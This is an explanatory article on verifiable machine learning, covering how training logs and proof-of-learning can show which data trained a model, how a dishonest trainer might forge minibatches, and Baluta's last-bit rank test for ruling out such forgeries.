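# Pre-deployment and post-deployment adversaries in verifiable machine learning: who controls the dataset and hyperparameters

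## Training logs and what they are used to prove

In verifiable machine learning, a post-deployment adversary is a dishonest model trainer who has already released a dataset and a log of the training run. This trainer can cheat only by lying about which examples from that dataset were used in a given training step. A pre-deployment adversary also chose the dataset and hyperparameters, and so has more ways to cheat. A check on the log that provably defeats a post-deployment adversary can still fail against a pre-deployment one.

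Verifiable machine learning is a set of methods that let an outsider check how a model was made without taking the trainer's word for it. Teodora Baluta, a computer scientist then at the National University of Singapore, introduced the terms "pre-deployment adversary" and "post-deployment adversary" in 2023, in her work on whether a training log can settle which data made a model. The answer depends on what the trainer controlled, because of how a single training step works and what a log of many steps contains.

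### One step of training

A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 of them, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Training usually starts with random parameter values and adjusts them gradually until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The loss function l measures how far the model's output for one example is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss, ∇l, lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter alone increased slightly. Moving every parameter a small amount against its gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example.

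Computing gradients for the whole dataset before every step would be slow, so trainers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They pick a small random set of examples, called a minibatch, average the gradients over it and take one step.

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (γ/k) Σ ∇l(f_{θ_t}(x_i), y_i), summed over i = 1, …, k

In this formula, θ_t is the parameters at step t, f_{θ_t} is the model with those parameters, (x_i, y_i) is an example with its correct answer, k is the number of examples in the minibatch, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. γ, k, the model architecture and the loss function are all hyperparameters, which the trainer fixes and the model does not learn. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, and each example is usually used in exactly one step per epoch.

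The separate gradients affect the result only through their sum. Suppose a model has a single parameter with value 5, a learning rate of 0.1, and a minibatch of two examples whose gradients are 3 and 5. The average gradient is 4, so the parameter moves to 4.6. Two other examples with gradients 2 and 6 would also have moved it to 4.6, and somebody who sees only 5 and 4.6 cannot tell which pair the trainer used. A different minibatch that yields the same next parameters, like the second pair, is called a forgery. With ResNet-20, the two sums would have to agree for about 270,000 parameters at once, which is much harder, and researchers have disagreed about whether a dishonest trainer can achieve this.

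### Logs and replay

A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters at one step. The execution trace, or training log, is the sequence of checkpoints together with the minibatch for each step. Given the trace, the dataset and the hyperparameters, a verifier can check any one step without redoing the others. To check the step that produced checkpoint t, the verifier loads checkpoint t−1, fetches the minibatch logged for that step, computes the average gradient, applies the update rule and compares the result with checkpoint t. The step passes if the difference is below a small threshold.

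Rerunning the whole training and comparing the finished models is not a reliable check, because even honest runs can produce different parameters. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, point out that two runs from different random starting points end at different and equally valid parameters, whereas a few steps from a known checkpoint with known minibatches come out nearly the same every time. Even if the starting point and the order of the minibatches are fixed, different graphics processors can still produce vastly different final parameters, according to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which a processor sums the same numbers affects the last digits. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging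 Attacks in Practice*, trace the variation to software that picks whichever order runs fastest on the machine. The discrepancy is tiny after one step but grows over thousands.

A software company that loses a program's build log can in principle build the program again and get a new one, but a lost training log can't be replaced by training the model again. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. In a dispute, however, the party under suspicion is usually the one that wrote this record.

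The proposal to treat such a record as evidence comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). It was meant to let a trainer show that it had spent the computation needed to produce a model and had carried out the steps correctly. The method builds on the same noise that spoils a full rerun, which also makes an honest trainer's many intermediate checkpoints impossible to guess in advance. A thief who copies the finished model has only the last checkpoint, so the intermediate ones can serve as a secret that only the real trainer knows.

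A proof-of-learning log has four parts:

- the checkpoints;
- the position in the dataset of every example in each minibatch;
- a cryptographic signature of those examples, so that the trainer cannot substitute others later;
- the hyperparameters and any other settings needed to repeat the updates.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it, with a timestamp if needed. This stops a rival from copying the log and claiming to have published it first. A trainer with private data can publish only the signatures of the training examples, then hand over the examples if a dispute arises.

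Saving every checkpoint of a large model takes a lot of storage, so Jia and colleagues let the trainer save one at regular intervals. A run of 50,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps leaves 500 checkpoints, and the verifier recomputes the 100 steps between two neighbours. The verifier replays only the stretches in each epoch where the parameters moved furthest, because a faked log is expected to contain suspicious jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training. A group with several of the same members later made fakes that pass verification with less work (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version robust to such attacks among the field's unsolved problems.

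Even a perfect replay of a training step shows only that the logged minibatch leads from one checkpoint to the next, not that the trainer used that minibatch. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the replay as a check of plausibility. Verifiers want to treat the log as proof that the model came from the data in it and from no other data, which is unsafe if forgeries exist.

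### Three disputes

The most familiar dispute is over whether a particular record was in the training data. Motivated by artists' class actions against machine-learning companies, Baluta asked in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* whether an algorithm could settle such cases beyond reasonable doubt for the parties and the court. This goal is called data non-repudiation. A trainer who used a record should be unable to deny it later, and a trainer who did not use it should be able to show that. A log can help in copyright cases where the trainer denies having used the work, but it would not decide every case. In the consolidated litigation against OpenAI, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the key issue is whether training on copyrighted works counts as fair use, which is a question of law rather than fact.

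A claimant without access to the log can run a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a record was among its training examples. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a trainer could answer such a test with a proof-of-learning log in which the record appears in no minibatch. A trainer that never used the record can produce this log honestly, but one that did would have to forge it by replacing every minibatch that contained the record without changing any checkpoint. If the record was in the dataset for ten epochs, it entered ten steps, and the forged log would pass a replay only if the trainer found a working substitute for all ten minibatches.

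Similar disputes arise over whether data has been removed from a model. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to be forgotten, which can require a model owner to erase the influence of someone's data after training. This is called machine unlearning. The thorough method is to retrain from scratch without the data. Because that takes a lot of computation, researchers have also devised shortcuts that adjust the existing parameters to approximate the result of retraining. With either method, the person has to trust the owner, and an obvious remedy is to demand a log of a training run that never uses the data.

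Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither a model's final parameters nor its sequence of checkpoints can show that the model has unlearned a person's data. Proof-of-learning was designed to guard against someone who steals a model and would have to fake the whole log. In an unlearning dispute, the suspect is the owner, who already has the log of the original run. The owner can swap out the minibatches that contained the person's data, keep all the old checkpoints and present the result as a record of retraining, without having changed the model at all. The researchers therefore concluded that an owner can only offer evidence of having followed a suitable procedure under outside scrutiny.

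The practical risk from forged training logs depends on how good the forgeries are. Suliman and colleagues measured the existing attacks and found that the forged updates missed their targets by far more than hardware differences would explain, often by several orders of magnitude, so an attentive verifier would probably catch an owner who used these attacks. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that minibatches able to forge an update would tend to look statistically odd. These findings don't refute the argument against relying on a log alone, which requires only that a good forgery be possible.

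Proof-of-learning was designed partly to settle ownership disputes. When two parties claim the same model, the one with a valid log of its training has the better case. A roughly similar dispute arose in South Korea in January 2026, when the head of one AI company accused another, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one, citing a 96.8% similarity in certain parameters. Upstage held a public session the next day. Digital Today reports that it showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online. The accuser apologised a day later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Neither outlet mentions anyone recomputing a training step. The log helped persuade an audience of experts, which is a weaker use than the one Jia and colleagues designed.

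In an ownership dispute, a rival who had the checkpoints could forge a second log for the same model by pairing them with different minibatches, and this log would be just as valid under replay as the first. Knowing which examples went into each step would then no longer identify the true owner, and the dispute would depend on who published first. A thief with only the finished model would have more work to do, because they would have to invent the whole sequence of checkpoints leading to the final parameters.

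### What "deployment" means here

In Baluta's terms "pre-deployment adversary" and "post-deployment adversary", "deployment" means releasing the training log and the dataset, not putting the model into service as in ordinary usage. After this release, the trainer can no longer change its account of what data the model was trained on.

Suppose a company starts selling an image generator in January and says nothing about its training data. In June a photographer suspects that it was trained on her pictures. In September the company publishes a dataset without her pictures, along with a training log that ends in the product's parameters. Until then the company could choose which dataset and hyperparameters to declare, so if it lied, it was a pre-deployment adversary, even though its product had been on the market for eight months. If it had published the dataset and checkpoints in January, it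 would have been in the position of a post-deployment adversary by September, able to choose only which examples from that dataset to report for each training step.

A developer can, without any bad intent, release a model before the materials needed to replay its training. On September 3, 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, and announced that each came with its parameters, code and training data for anyone to inspect and reproduce (MBZUAI, 2026). The model card for the largest, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed only the final checkpoint as released, with the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code to follow. People could already run that model, but nobody outside the university could yet replay any step of its training.

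## The adversary who can only choose minibatches

A post-deployment adversary has already released the dataset, hyperparameters and every checkpoint, and can lie only about the minibatches. Every example in a false minibatch has to come from the released dataset, and training on the minibatch has to turn one released checkpoint into the next, because an honest verifier will replay the step. Nothing else limits the adversary, who knows the true minibatches and can use any amount of computing power to look for replacements.

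### The one-step forgery game

Baluta states the problem as a game, a format privacy researchers took from cryptography. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks that infer private information about training data, defines a privacy game as an experiment involving chance in which an adversary interacts with a challenger. The rules fix what each player knows and may choose. A proof that the adversary cannot win therefore covers every strategy the rules allow, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

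In Baluta's forgery game the challenger is the verifier, and there are three phases.

| Phase | What is open | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Dataset | Neither player: it is a random sample from a data distribution |
| Setup | Hyperparameters and number of steps | Neither player: the rules fix them in advance |
| Setup | Initial parameters | Neither player: they are a random draw from a known distribution |
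| Setup | Minibatch for every step | The verifier, at random |
| Tracing | Nothing | Nobody: the verifier runs the training |
| Forgery | Step to attack | The verifier or the adversary (Baluta gives both versions) |
| Forgery | Replacement minibatch | The adversary |

During setup, the verifier writes each minibatch as a string of bits, one for every example in the dataset. Each bit is 1 if the example is in the minibatch and 0 otherwise. With five examples and a batch size of two, 01001 stands for the second and fifth examples. Once these strings are set, nothing else in the run can vary, so the same strings always give the same checkpoints.

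In the forgery phase, the adversary sees all the checkpoints and the true minibatches. It wins if it can produce a forgery for one step that matches the next checkpoint exactly.

In a real dispute the trainer has trained the model, but in this game the verifier does, which guarantees that the original log is true. The game therefore tests only whether someone who knows the true log can write a false one that fits the same checkpoints.

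Baluta's description of the game and her pseudocode differ on who picks the step. In the description, the verifier picks it at random, and the adversary's score is its probability of winning over all possible steps. In the pseudocode, the adversary picks it. If only one step in a run of 1,000 has a forgery, an adversary who faces a random step wins one game in 1,000, while an adversary who picks the step always wins. Baluta's proof holds under both versions because it deals with one checkpoint at a time. If the proof's conditions hold at a checkpoint, the adversary has no chance of winning there, whoever chose it.

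In their version of the game, Suliman and colleagues let the verifier pick the step at random, but they allow the adversary to use any valid example as a replacement, such as any image with pixel values between 0 and 255, whether or not it is in the dataset. This makes their adversary stronger than a post-deployment one, so a proof that covers only replacements from the dataset does not rule out a win in their game.

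### Forgery as an equation

Let g_i be the gradient of example i at the checkpoint where the step starts. Let r_i be the example's bit in the true minibatch and r̂_i its bit in the replacement. Both minibatches start from the same parameters and use the same learning rate and batch size, so they reach the same next checkpoint exactly when their gradients have the same sum:

Σ r_i g_i = Σ r̂_i g_i, summed over all m examples in the dataset

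Moving everything to one side gives Σ z_i g_i = 0, where z_i = r_i − r̂_i. Each z_i has only three possible values. It is 1 for an example that the replacement drops, −1 for an example that it adds, and 0 for an example that is in both minibatches or in neither. With the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G, the condition becomes:

Gz = 0, with every z_i in {−1, 0, 1}

G has one column per example and one row per parameter. Setting every z_i to 0 always solves the equation, but then the trainer has changed nothing. A forgery is a nonzero solution. It must have as many 1s as −1s, because both minibatches contain the same number of examples.

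Take a model with two parameters and a dataset of four examples, whose gradients at some checkpoint are:

- example 1: (1, 0)
- example 2: (0, 1)
- example 3: (2, −1)
- example 4: (−1, 2)

Suppose the trainer used examples 1 and 2, whose gradients sum to (1, 1). The gradients of examples 3 and 4 also sum to (1, 1), so that pair is a forgery, with z = (1, 1, −1, −1). If the parameters were (5, 5) and the learning rate 0.1, either pair would move them to (4.95, 4.95).

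Whether a forgery exists depends on the minibatch as well as the dataset. The other four pairs sum to (3, −1), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−1, 3), which are all different, so a step that used examples 1 and 3 could not be forged. A small change to one gradient can also remove a forgery. If example 4 had the gradient (−1, 3), examples 3 and 4 would sum to (1, 2), and no two pairs would have the same sum.

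Duplicate records are the simplest source of forgeries. Two identical records have the same gradient at every checkpoint, so a trainer can always report one in place of the other. Thudi and colleagues compare them to identical Lego bricks borrowed from two friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder can return the other friend's spare without changing what was built. Suliman and colleagues rule out such swaps by counting two minibatches as distinct only if one contains an example whose content is missing from the other.

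A record unlike any other in the dataset may have no replacement. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* proves this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on one example at a time. In that model, a record's gradient is the record multiplied by the prediction error. If only one medical record has a nonzero entry for a rare disease, no other record can produce the same gradient, unless the model already predicts that record's label perfectly, in which case its gradient is zero.

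Real datasets are far too large for this kind of inspection. MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, has more than 10^216 possible minibatches of 64 images. Nobody can try them all, so a failed search for a forgery does not prove that none exists. Baluta instead looked for conditions that a verifier can check at a given checkpoint to rule out every forgery there, which led to a test on the last bits of the gradients.

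Baluta also describes an unforgeable step as collision-resistant, a term cryptographers use for hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Different inputs with the same fingerprint, called collisions, must therefore exist, and security depends on nobody being able to find them. An unforgeable step gives a stronger guarantee, because the dataset contains no second minibatch that collides with the first.

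### One step, a whole trace or a final model

To forge one step, the trainer finds another minibatch that leads from one checkpoint to the next. To forge a whole trace, the trainer keeps every checkpoint and replaces the minibatch at every step that used the disputed record. To forge a final model, the trainer finds a different sequence of checkpoints, with its own minibatches, that ends at the same parameters.

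A trainer can win the one-step game without removing the disputed record. The rules require only that the new minibatch differ from the old one, so a replacement that keeps a photographer's picture and changes two others counts as a win. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a way to verify that a model owner has deleted data, defines a game closer to the dispute, in which the replacement must avoid every record the owner is supposed to have deleted. Baluta's easier winning condition makes her impossibility proof stronger, because if no different minibatch works, no minibatch without the picture works either.

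The replacement in *zkUnlearner* may also differ in size from the original, which changes the equation. A single example with gradient h can replace a pair with gradients g_1 and g_2 if h is their average, that is, if g_1 + g_2 − 2h = 0. The coefficient −2 is impossible in Baluta's game, where every minibatch has the same size. If the trainer has declared a fixed batch size, a verifier can reject this replacement by counting the examples.

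Thudi and colleagues studied when examples from one dataset can replace those from another throughout a whole trace with no error. They proved that this is possible in both directions, for every trace, only if the two datasets can produce exactly the same sequences of checkpoints, given the same starting parameters and hyperparameters.

A replacement that works at one step may fail at another, because gradients change with the parameters. Suppose the trainer in the four-example case used examples 1 and 2 at steps 1 and 9, and wants to deny using example 1. At step 1 it can report examples 3 and 4 instead. By step 9 only the gradient of example 4 has changed, to (−1, 3), so no other pair gives the same sum as examples 1 and 2. The trainer must either admit to using example 1 at step 9 or report a minibatch that fails the replay.

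The verifier therefore has an advantage, because the cheat fails if even one of the steps that used the disputed record can't be forged. If a record was used in ten steps and each independently had a 90% chance of being forgeable, all ten would be forgeable only about 35% of the time. In practice, some steps are harder to forge than others. When Suliman and colleagues tried to replace single examples with close matches, the errors were larger when the model's loss on the example was high, as it can be early in training.

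But an owner can prepare for many claims at once. In the method from *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, the owner splits the dataset into a few parts at each training step and, for each part, stores a replacement minibatch that contains none of its records. When somebody later asks about a record, the owner uses the stored replacements only for the steps that included it. For 5,000 records and 200 candidate minibatches per search, this can cut gradient calculations per training step from 1,000,000 to 1,500. The replacements in these experiments were only approximate, but the owner's workload would not be an obstacle if good ones existed.

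The unforgeable step must also be one that used the disputed record. If the trainer used a picture at steps 12 and 40, an unforgeable step 7 doesn't help the photographer. Because a forged log hides where the picture was used, the verifier doesn't know which steps to test. If each example enters exactly one step per epoch, the verifier can test a whole epoch. When every step in that epoch passes the replay and is unforgeable, the logged minibatches are the true ones, and a picture missing from all of them was not in the training data. In Baluta's game, the verifier draws each minibatch anew from the full dataset, so a record can miss an entire epoch, and the verifier has to check every step.

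Even an unforgeable trace does not rule out a forged final model, because another sequence of checkpoints might end at the same parameters. Jia and colleagues had already distinguished this attack, which they call stochastic spoofing, from recreating the original log exactly. Fang and colleagues judged that a cheat was unlikely to reach known final parameters by training on the original data in a different order. According to Suliman and colleagues, existing attacks that invent new checkpoints rely on gradients close to zero, so that each step barely moves the parameters and passes the check almost regardless of the data. Whether such an attack can work with ordinary training steps is an open question.

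### The repudiation game

The one-step game starts from a true log, but in a dispute over training data nobody except the trainer knows whether the log is true. Baluta describes this situation in a separate repudiation game, which follows a dispute from the release of the model to the verdict:

1. The trainer releases the final parameters and claims to have used dataset D1.
2. A claimant suspects that the trainer really used D2, which consists of D1 and the claimant's record x.
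3. The trainer releases a training log. A trusted third party replays it, checks that it ends at the released parameters, and looks for x in D1.

An honest trainer passes these checks. A dishonest trainer who used D2 passes only if it can construct a valid log from D1, in which case the third party wrongly concludes that x was never used.

The adversary also has a different task in each game. In the one-step game, it has to reproduce one known checkpoint with any different minibatch. In the repudiation game, it has to account for the whole model without using x. How hard this is depends on what it released at the start. A trainer who released only the final parameters is a pre-deployment adversary. If it also named D1, it has to use that dataset but can look for a new sequence of checkpoints that ends at the same parameters. Baluta leaves open whether this is possible. If it released the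 checkpoints as well, it can choose only the minibatches, and the one-step game applies to every step.

Even then, the third party has to include x when testing whether a step is unforgeable. Suppose x is example 1 from the four-example case, so D1 contains only examples 2, 3 and 4. The trainer used examples 1 and 2, but the log lists examples 3 and 4. Within D1, no other pair has the sum (1, 1), so the logged minibatch looks like the only possible one. Adding x to the matrix G shows that examples 1 and 2 have the same sum.

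## A test that works when the dataset is fixed

To rule out forgery at a checkpoint, a verifier must show that Gz = 0 has no nonzero solution whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, where G is the matrix that holds the gradient of every example in the dataset. Baluta's least-significant-bit (LSB) test uses only the last binary digit of each number in G. These digits form a table with one column per example. If no group of columns sums to zero modulo 2, no forgery from the dataset exists at that checkpoint. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

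### Why simpler arguments fall short

Forgeries could be very unlikely, because a replacement minibatch would have to match a separate sum for every parameter. LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has 61,706 parameters. Baluta calculates that if each gradient contained e bits of randomness even to somebody who knew all the others, the probability of any forgery would be at most C(m, k)²/2^e, where C(m, k) is the number of possible minibatches of k examples from a dataset of m. For MNIST and minibatches of 64, this bound becomes tiny once e is well above 1,440, or about one bit for every 43 parameters.

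It is hard to prove that the gradients contain that much randomness. Baluta plotted one entry of the LeNet5 gradient across MNIST and found that its values looked roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve, but they failed a standard statistical test for that distribution. Without a formula for how gradients vary, nobody can prove a value for e. Even a good bound would only show that a forgery is improbable, and a court may want to know about one particular checkpoint.

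Another option is to show that the gradients are linearly independent, which means that no combination of them adds up to zero unless every coefficient is zero. This would rule out forgery, but it is stronger than necessary because a forgery can only use the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. Searching for a combination with only those coefficients is a form of integer programming, which is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time.

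Baluta also considered a geometric approach. The whole-number solutions of Gz = 0 form a lattice, a regularly spaced set of points. A forgery would be a nonzero lattice point close to the origin, because with minibatches of 64 at most 128 entries of z can differ from zero. A verifier could therefore rule out forgery by proving that no such point exists. But finding the distance from the origin to the nearest nonzero point is so hard in general that cryptographers base encryption schemes on its difficulty.

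### Why the arithmetic has to be fixed-point

The equation Gz = 0 relies on a minibatch's gradients having the same sum in any order. This fails in ordinary training software, which uses floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. At several stages of training, Baluta added up the gradients of a minibatch of 1,024 examples in 1,000 random orders. Every order gave a different sum, with differences between about 10^−17 and 10^−12.

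If forgery means a match on every bit, an honest trainer who logs the right examples could fail the replay because the verifier's computer added their gradients in a different order. Rounding can also create matches that the exact equation rules out. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.1 and 100 + 0.2 both round to 100, so exchanging one small gradient for the other would not change the result.

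Setting the software to add numbers in a fixed order partly solves the honest trainer's problem. Suliman and colleagues replayed LeNet5 training this way and got zero error when both runs used the same model of graphics processor. The verifier then has to reproduce the order of addition as well, and rounding can still create false matches.

Baluta therefore defines exact forgery only for fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a fixed number of binary digits after the point. With two such digits, every number is a whole multiple of 0.25, so adding two of them is as exact as adding whole numbers. A sum too large for the available digits wraps around, like a car's odometer, but the order of addition still doesn't matter.

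Multiplication is less reliable, because a product may need more digits than the format allows. With one binary digit after the point, ½ × ½ rounds down to 0, so (½ × ½) × 4 is 0 while ½ × (½ × 4) is 1. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for checking whether columns are independent, repeatedly multiplies rows and subtracts them from one another, so it can give wrong answers when the result depends on how the multiplications are grouped.

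Keeping only the last bit of each number avoids this problem. With only the values 0 and 1, and with 1 + 1 = 0, addition, multiplication and division obey all the usual laws, so mathematicians call this system a field. Keeping the last two bits would not work, because arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 3 wraps around at 4, so 2 × 2 = 0 and nothing multiplied by 2 gives 1.

### The proof

Computers usually store negative fixed-point numbers in two's complement. To turn x into −x, the computer flips every bit and then adds 1 in the last place. Both steps flip the last bit, so x and −x have the same last bit. For example, with four bits before the point and two after it, 1.25 is 0001.01 and −1.25 is 1110.11.

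The last bit shows whether a number is an odd or even multiple of the smallest unit. Adding or subtracting an odd multiple switches a total between even and odd. The higher bits behave less simply because carries from lower bits can change them.

The proof starts by supposing that a forgery exists:

1. Some z with entries −1, 0 and 1, not all zero, satisfies Gz = 0.
2. Measure every gradient in the smallest fixed-point unit, so that all the entries of G are whole numbers. This does not affect which z solve the equation.
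3. Each row of Gz adds up to 0, which is even. Changing a −1 in z to a 1 cannot make an even total odd, so every row remains even when all the −1s become 1s.
4. The examples with a 1 are now a nonempty group whose last bits add up to an even number in every row. Their columns cancel out in the table of last bits.

So every forgery produces a group of columns that cancels out. If the table has no such group, no forgery exists. Such a table has full column rank, meaning that all its columns are independent of one another, and the verifier can check this by Gaussian elimination. The proof also holds if a sum wraps around, because wrapping changes the sum by an even number of units.

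This argument does not depend on the true minibatch, so a single pass covers every minibatch the trainer could have drawn from the dataset at that checkpoint, and the verifier can run the test without trusting the log. *zkUnlearner* states that the result holds even if the adversary fully controls the randomness, meaning the choice of minibatches.

A pass also rules out replacements of a different size, provided the computer calculates the averages exactly. For instance, if one example could replace a pair, g_1 + g_2 would equal 2h. Every entry of 2h is even, so the last bits of g_1 and g_2 would cancel out and the test would fail.

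The training method limits the proof in two ways. The proof compares sums of gradients, so it ignores the rounding that occurs when training multiplies them by the learning rate. It also requires that an example's gradient not depend on the other examples in its minibatch. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside a network using averages over the minibatch, violates this requirement. Baluta left it out of the networks she tested, as earlier researchers on forgery had done.

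### A worked example

Baluta illustrates the test with three examples and a three-parameter model, using numbers with four binary digits before the point and two after it.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 1.0 = 0001.00 | −2.0 = 1110.00 | 0.25 = 0000.01 |
| Parameter 2 | 2.0 = 0010.00 | 1.25 = 0001.01 | 2.0 = 0010.00 |
| Parameter 3 | 3.75 = 0011.11 | 2.0 = 0010.00 | 1.0 = 0001.00 |

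The last bits of the three rows are 0 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 0. Each row has a single 1, each in a different column. Any group of columns therefore leaves a 1 in at least one row, so no group cancels out. The rank is 3 and the checkpoint is unforgeable.

The answer is easy to check directly here. Examples 1 and 2 sum to (−1, 3.25, 5.75), examples 1 and 3 to (1.25, 4, 4.75), and examples 2 and 3 to (−1.75, 3.25, 3). All three sums are different, as the test guarantees. For a large dataset, the verifier could not list all the sums but could still compute the rank.

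### When the test is inconclusive

The rank can be low even when no forgery exists. For instance, if two examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2), measured in the smallest unit, the gradients are linearly independent, so no forgery is possible. But all their last bits are 0, so the rank is 0.

The earlier case with four examples and two parameters shows a different obstacle. Changing one gradient removed the forgery, but the table of last bits has rank 2 before and after the change, and the test needs rank 4. The table can't reach rank 4 because a table's rank never exceeds its number of rows.

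The test can therefore pass only if the model has at least as many parameters as the dataset has examples. Baluta's pseudocode compares the rank with the smaller of the parameter count and the example count. This comparison is safe only because her procedure first checks that the parameters outnumber the examples. Without that check, the four-example case would pass with rank 2, even though one of its minibatches has a forgery.

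Duplicate records also prevent a pass, because their identical columns cancel out. A single duplicated image would make the test inconclusive at every step. A verifier could merge the copies first. A pass would then mean that the trainer can only exchange one copy for another.

Examples that the model has already learned well can cause a similar problem. If every entry of a gradient is smaller than the smallest fixed-point unit, the stored gradient is zero, and so is its column of last bits. Two such examples are interchangeable, so the inconclusive result here reflects an actual weakness.

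A verifier who gets an inconclusive result can sometimes check further. Every forgery must appear as a group of columns that cancels out, and if the rank is only two short, the table has exactly three such groups. With minibatches of 64, the verifier can discard any group of more than 128 examples. For each remaining group, the verifier must then check whether some choice of plus and minus signs makes the full gradients add up to zero.

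The verifier could also replace the last bits with remainders after division by an odd prime. Since 1 and −1 both leave nonzero remainders, a forgery would still produce a nonzero solution, which full rank would rule out. Modulo 3, the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) are independent and pass. This version works only if the sums don't wrap around, because wrapping changes a sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of an odd prime. Baluta's test uses 2, so it works even when sums wrap around.

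### How often real checkpoints pass

To run the test, the verifier loads a checkpoint, computes a separate gradient for each example, keeps the chosen bit of every entry and finds the rank by Gaussian elimination. Baluta wrote the test in fewer than 100 lines of C++, packing 64 bits into each machine word to add 64 entries at once. She ran it on random checkpoints from the early epochs of training, using the same three kinds of network that earlier researchers had used to study forgery. Two of the networks used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training.

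| Network | Parameters | Dataset | Checkpoints that passed | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 61,706 | MNIST | 25 of 25 | about 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini | 1,487,370 | CIFAR10 | 25 of 25 | 1,291 seconds (22 minutes) |
| VGG-mini | 5,742,986 | CIFAR10 | 5 of 5 | 9,588 seconds (2 hours 40 minutes) |

Thudi and colleagues, among others, had reported successful forgeries in these setups. The findings are compatible because the earlier researchers accepted a replacement whose result was close to the true checkpoint, while Baluta required every bit to match.

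Random bits would nearly always pass too. *Probably correct row echelon form in the F4 algorithm* (Demin, 2026) gives the exact probability that a random matrix has full rank. For a square table of random 0s and 1s, it is about 29%, but each additional row roughly halves the chance of failure. With ten more rows than columns, the table fails less than once in 1,000 times. Baluta's LeNet5 tables had 36,106 more rows than columns. She expected the last bits of real gradients to be close enough to random, and at high precision they evidently were.

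### How many binary digits the test needs

Baluta's networks trained in 64-bit floating point, so she had to convert their gradients before testing them. In the main experiments she kept 26 binary digits after the point and used the 26th as the last bit. She then repeated the test on five LeNet5 checkpoints, keeping between 1 and 24 digits. The table below gives the rank for some of these settings. Full rank is 25,600.

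| Binary digits after the point | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,121 | 6,794 | 2,727 | 4,422 | 2,542 |
| 7 | 15,105 | 22,588 | 13,848 | 19,127 | 12,306 |
| 13 | 24,785 | 25,594 | 24,547 | 25,565 | 23,991 |
| 14 | 25,276 | 25,600 | 25,123 | 25,593 | 24,852 |
| 17 | 25,595 | 25,600 | 25,575 | 25,600 | 25,593 |
| 20 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,598 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
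| 21 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,600 |

The second checkpoint reached full rank at 14 digits, but it took at least 21 digits for all five to do so. At 21 digits, the smallest unit is about 0.0000005. With one digit, the unit is 0.5, and most gradient entries are far smaller than that, so nearly all the last bits are 0.

The proof applies to the numbers that the computer actually added, so a verifier can't just choose a precision at which the test passes. Cutting off later digits can hide a forgery. For example, the minibatches {1.5, 1.5} and {3, 0} have the same sum, but without their fractions the sums are 2 and 3. If training used fixed-point arithmetic, its precision would determine which bit to test. These networks used floating point, so the experiments show that realistic gradients tend to pass the test but don't strictly prove that the original training steps were unforgeable.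 Baluta acknowledges that carries from the discarded digits could matter, but expects them only to make the last bits more random.

The results also may not extend to the shorter number formats that many trainers use to save time. One of these, bfloat16, stores seven binary digits after the leading 1, according to Suliman and colleagues. A gradient entry of about 0.001 in that format has no binary digits beyond the 17th place, so its 26th digit is always 0. Enough entries like this would lower the rank. Training entirely in fixed-point arithmetic would avoid the conversion. Researchers have built systems that do this with good accuracy, but standard software uses floating point.

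### How much of the dataset the experiments covered

Each test in the main experiments used 400 minibatches of 64 images, or 25,600 images. That is about 43% of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 51% of CIFAR10's 50,000. A pass proves that no two minibatches made from those images have the same sum. It does not rule out matching sums for minibatches that contain any of the other images, and one untested image could be enough to complete a forgery.

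The sample may not have included the minibatch that the trainer used. If the sample was drawn at random from MNIST, the chance that it contained all 64 images from a given training step is less than one in 10^23. In a real dispute, a verifier would have to include every image from the released dataset in the sample, along with the disputed record if it is missing from the dataset.

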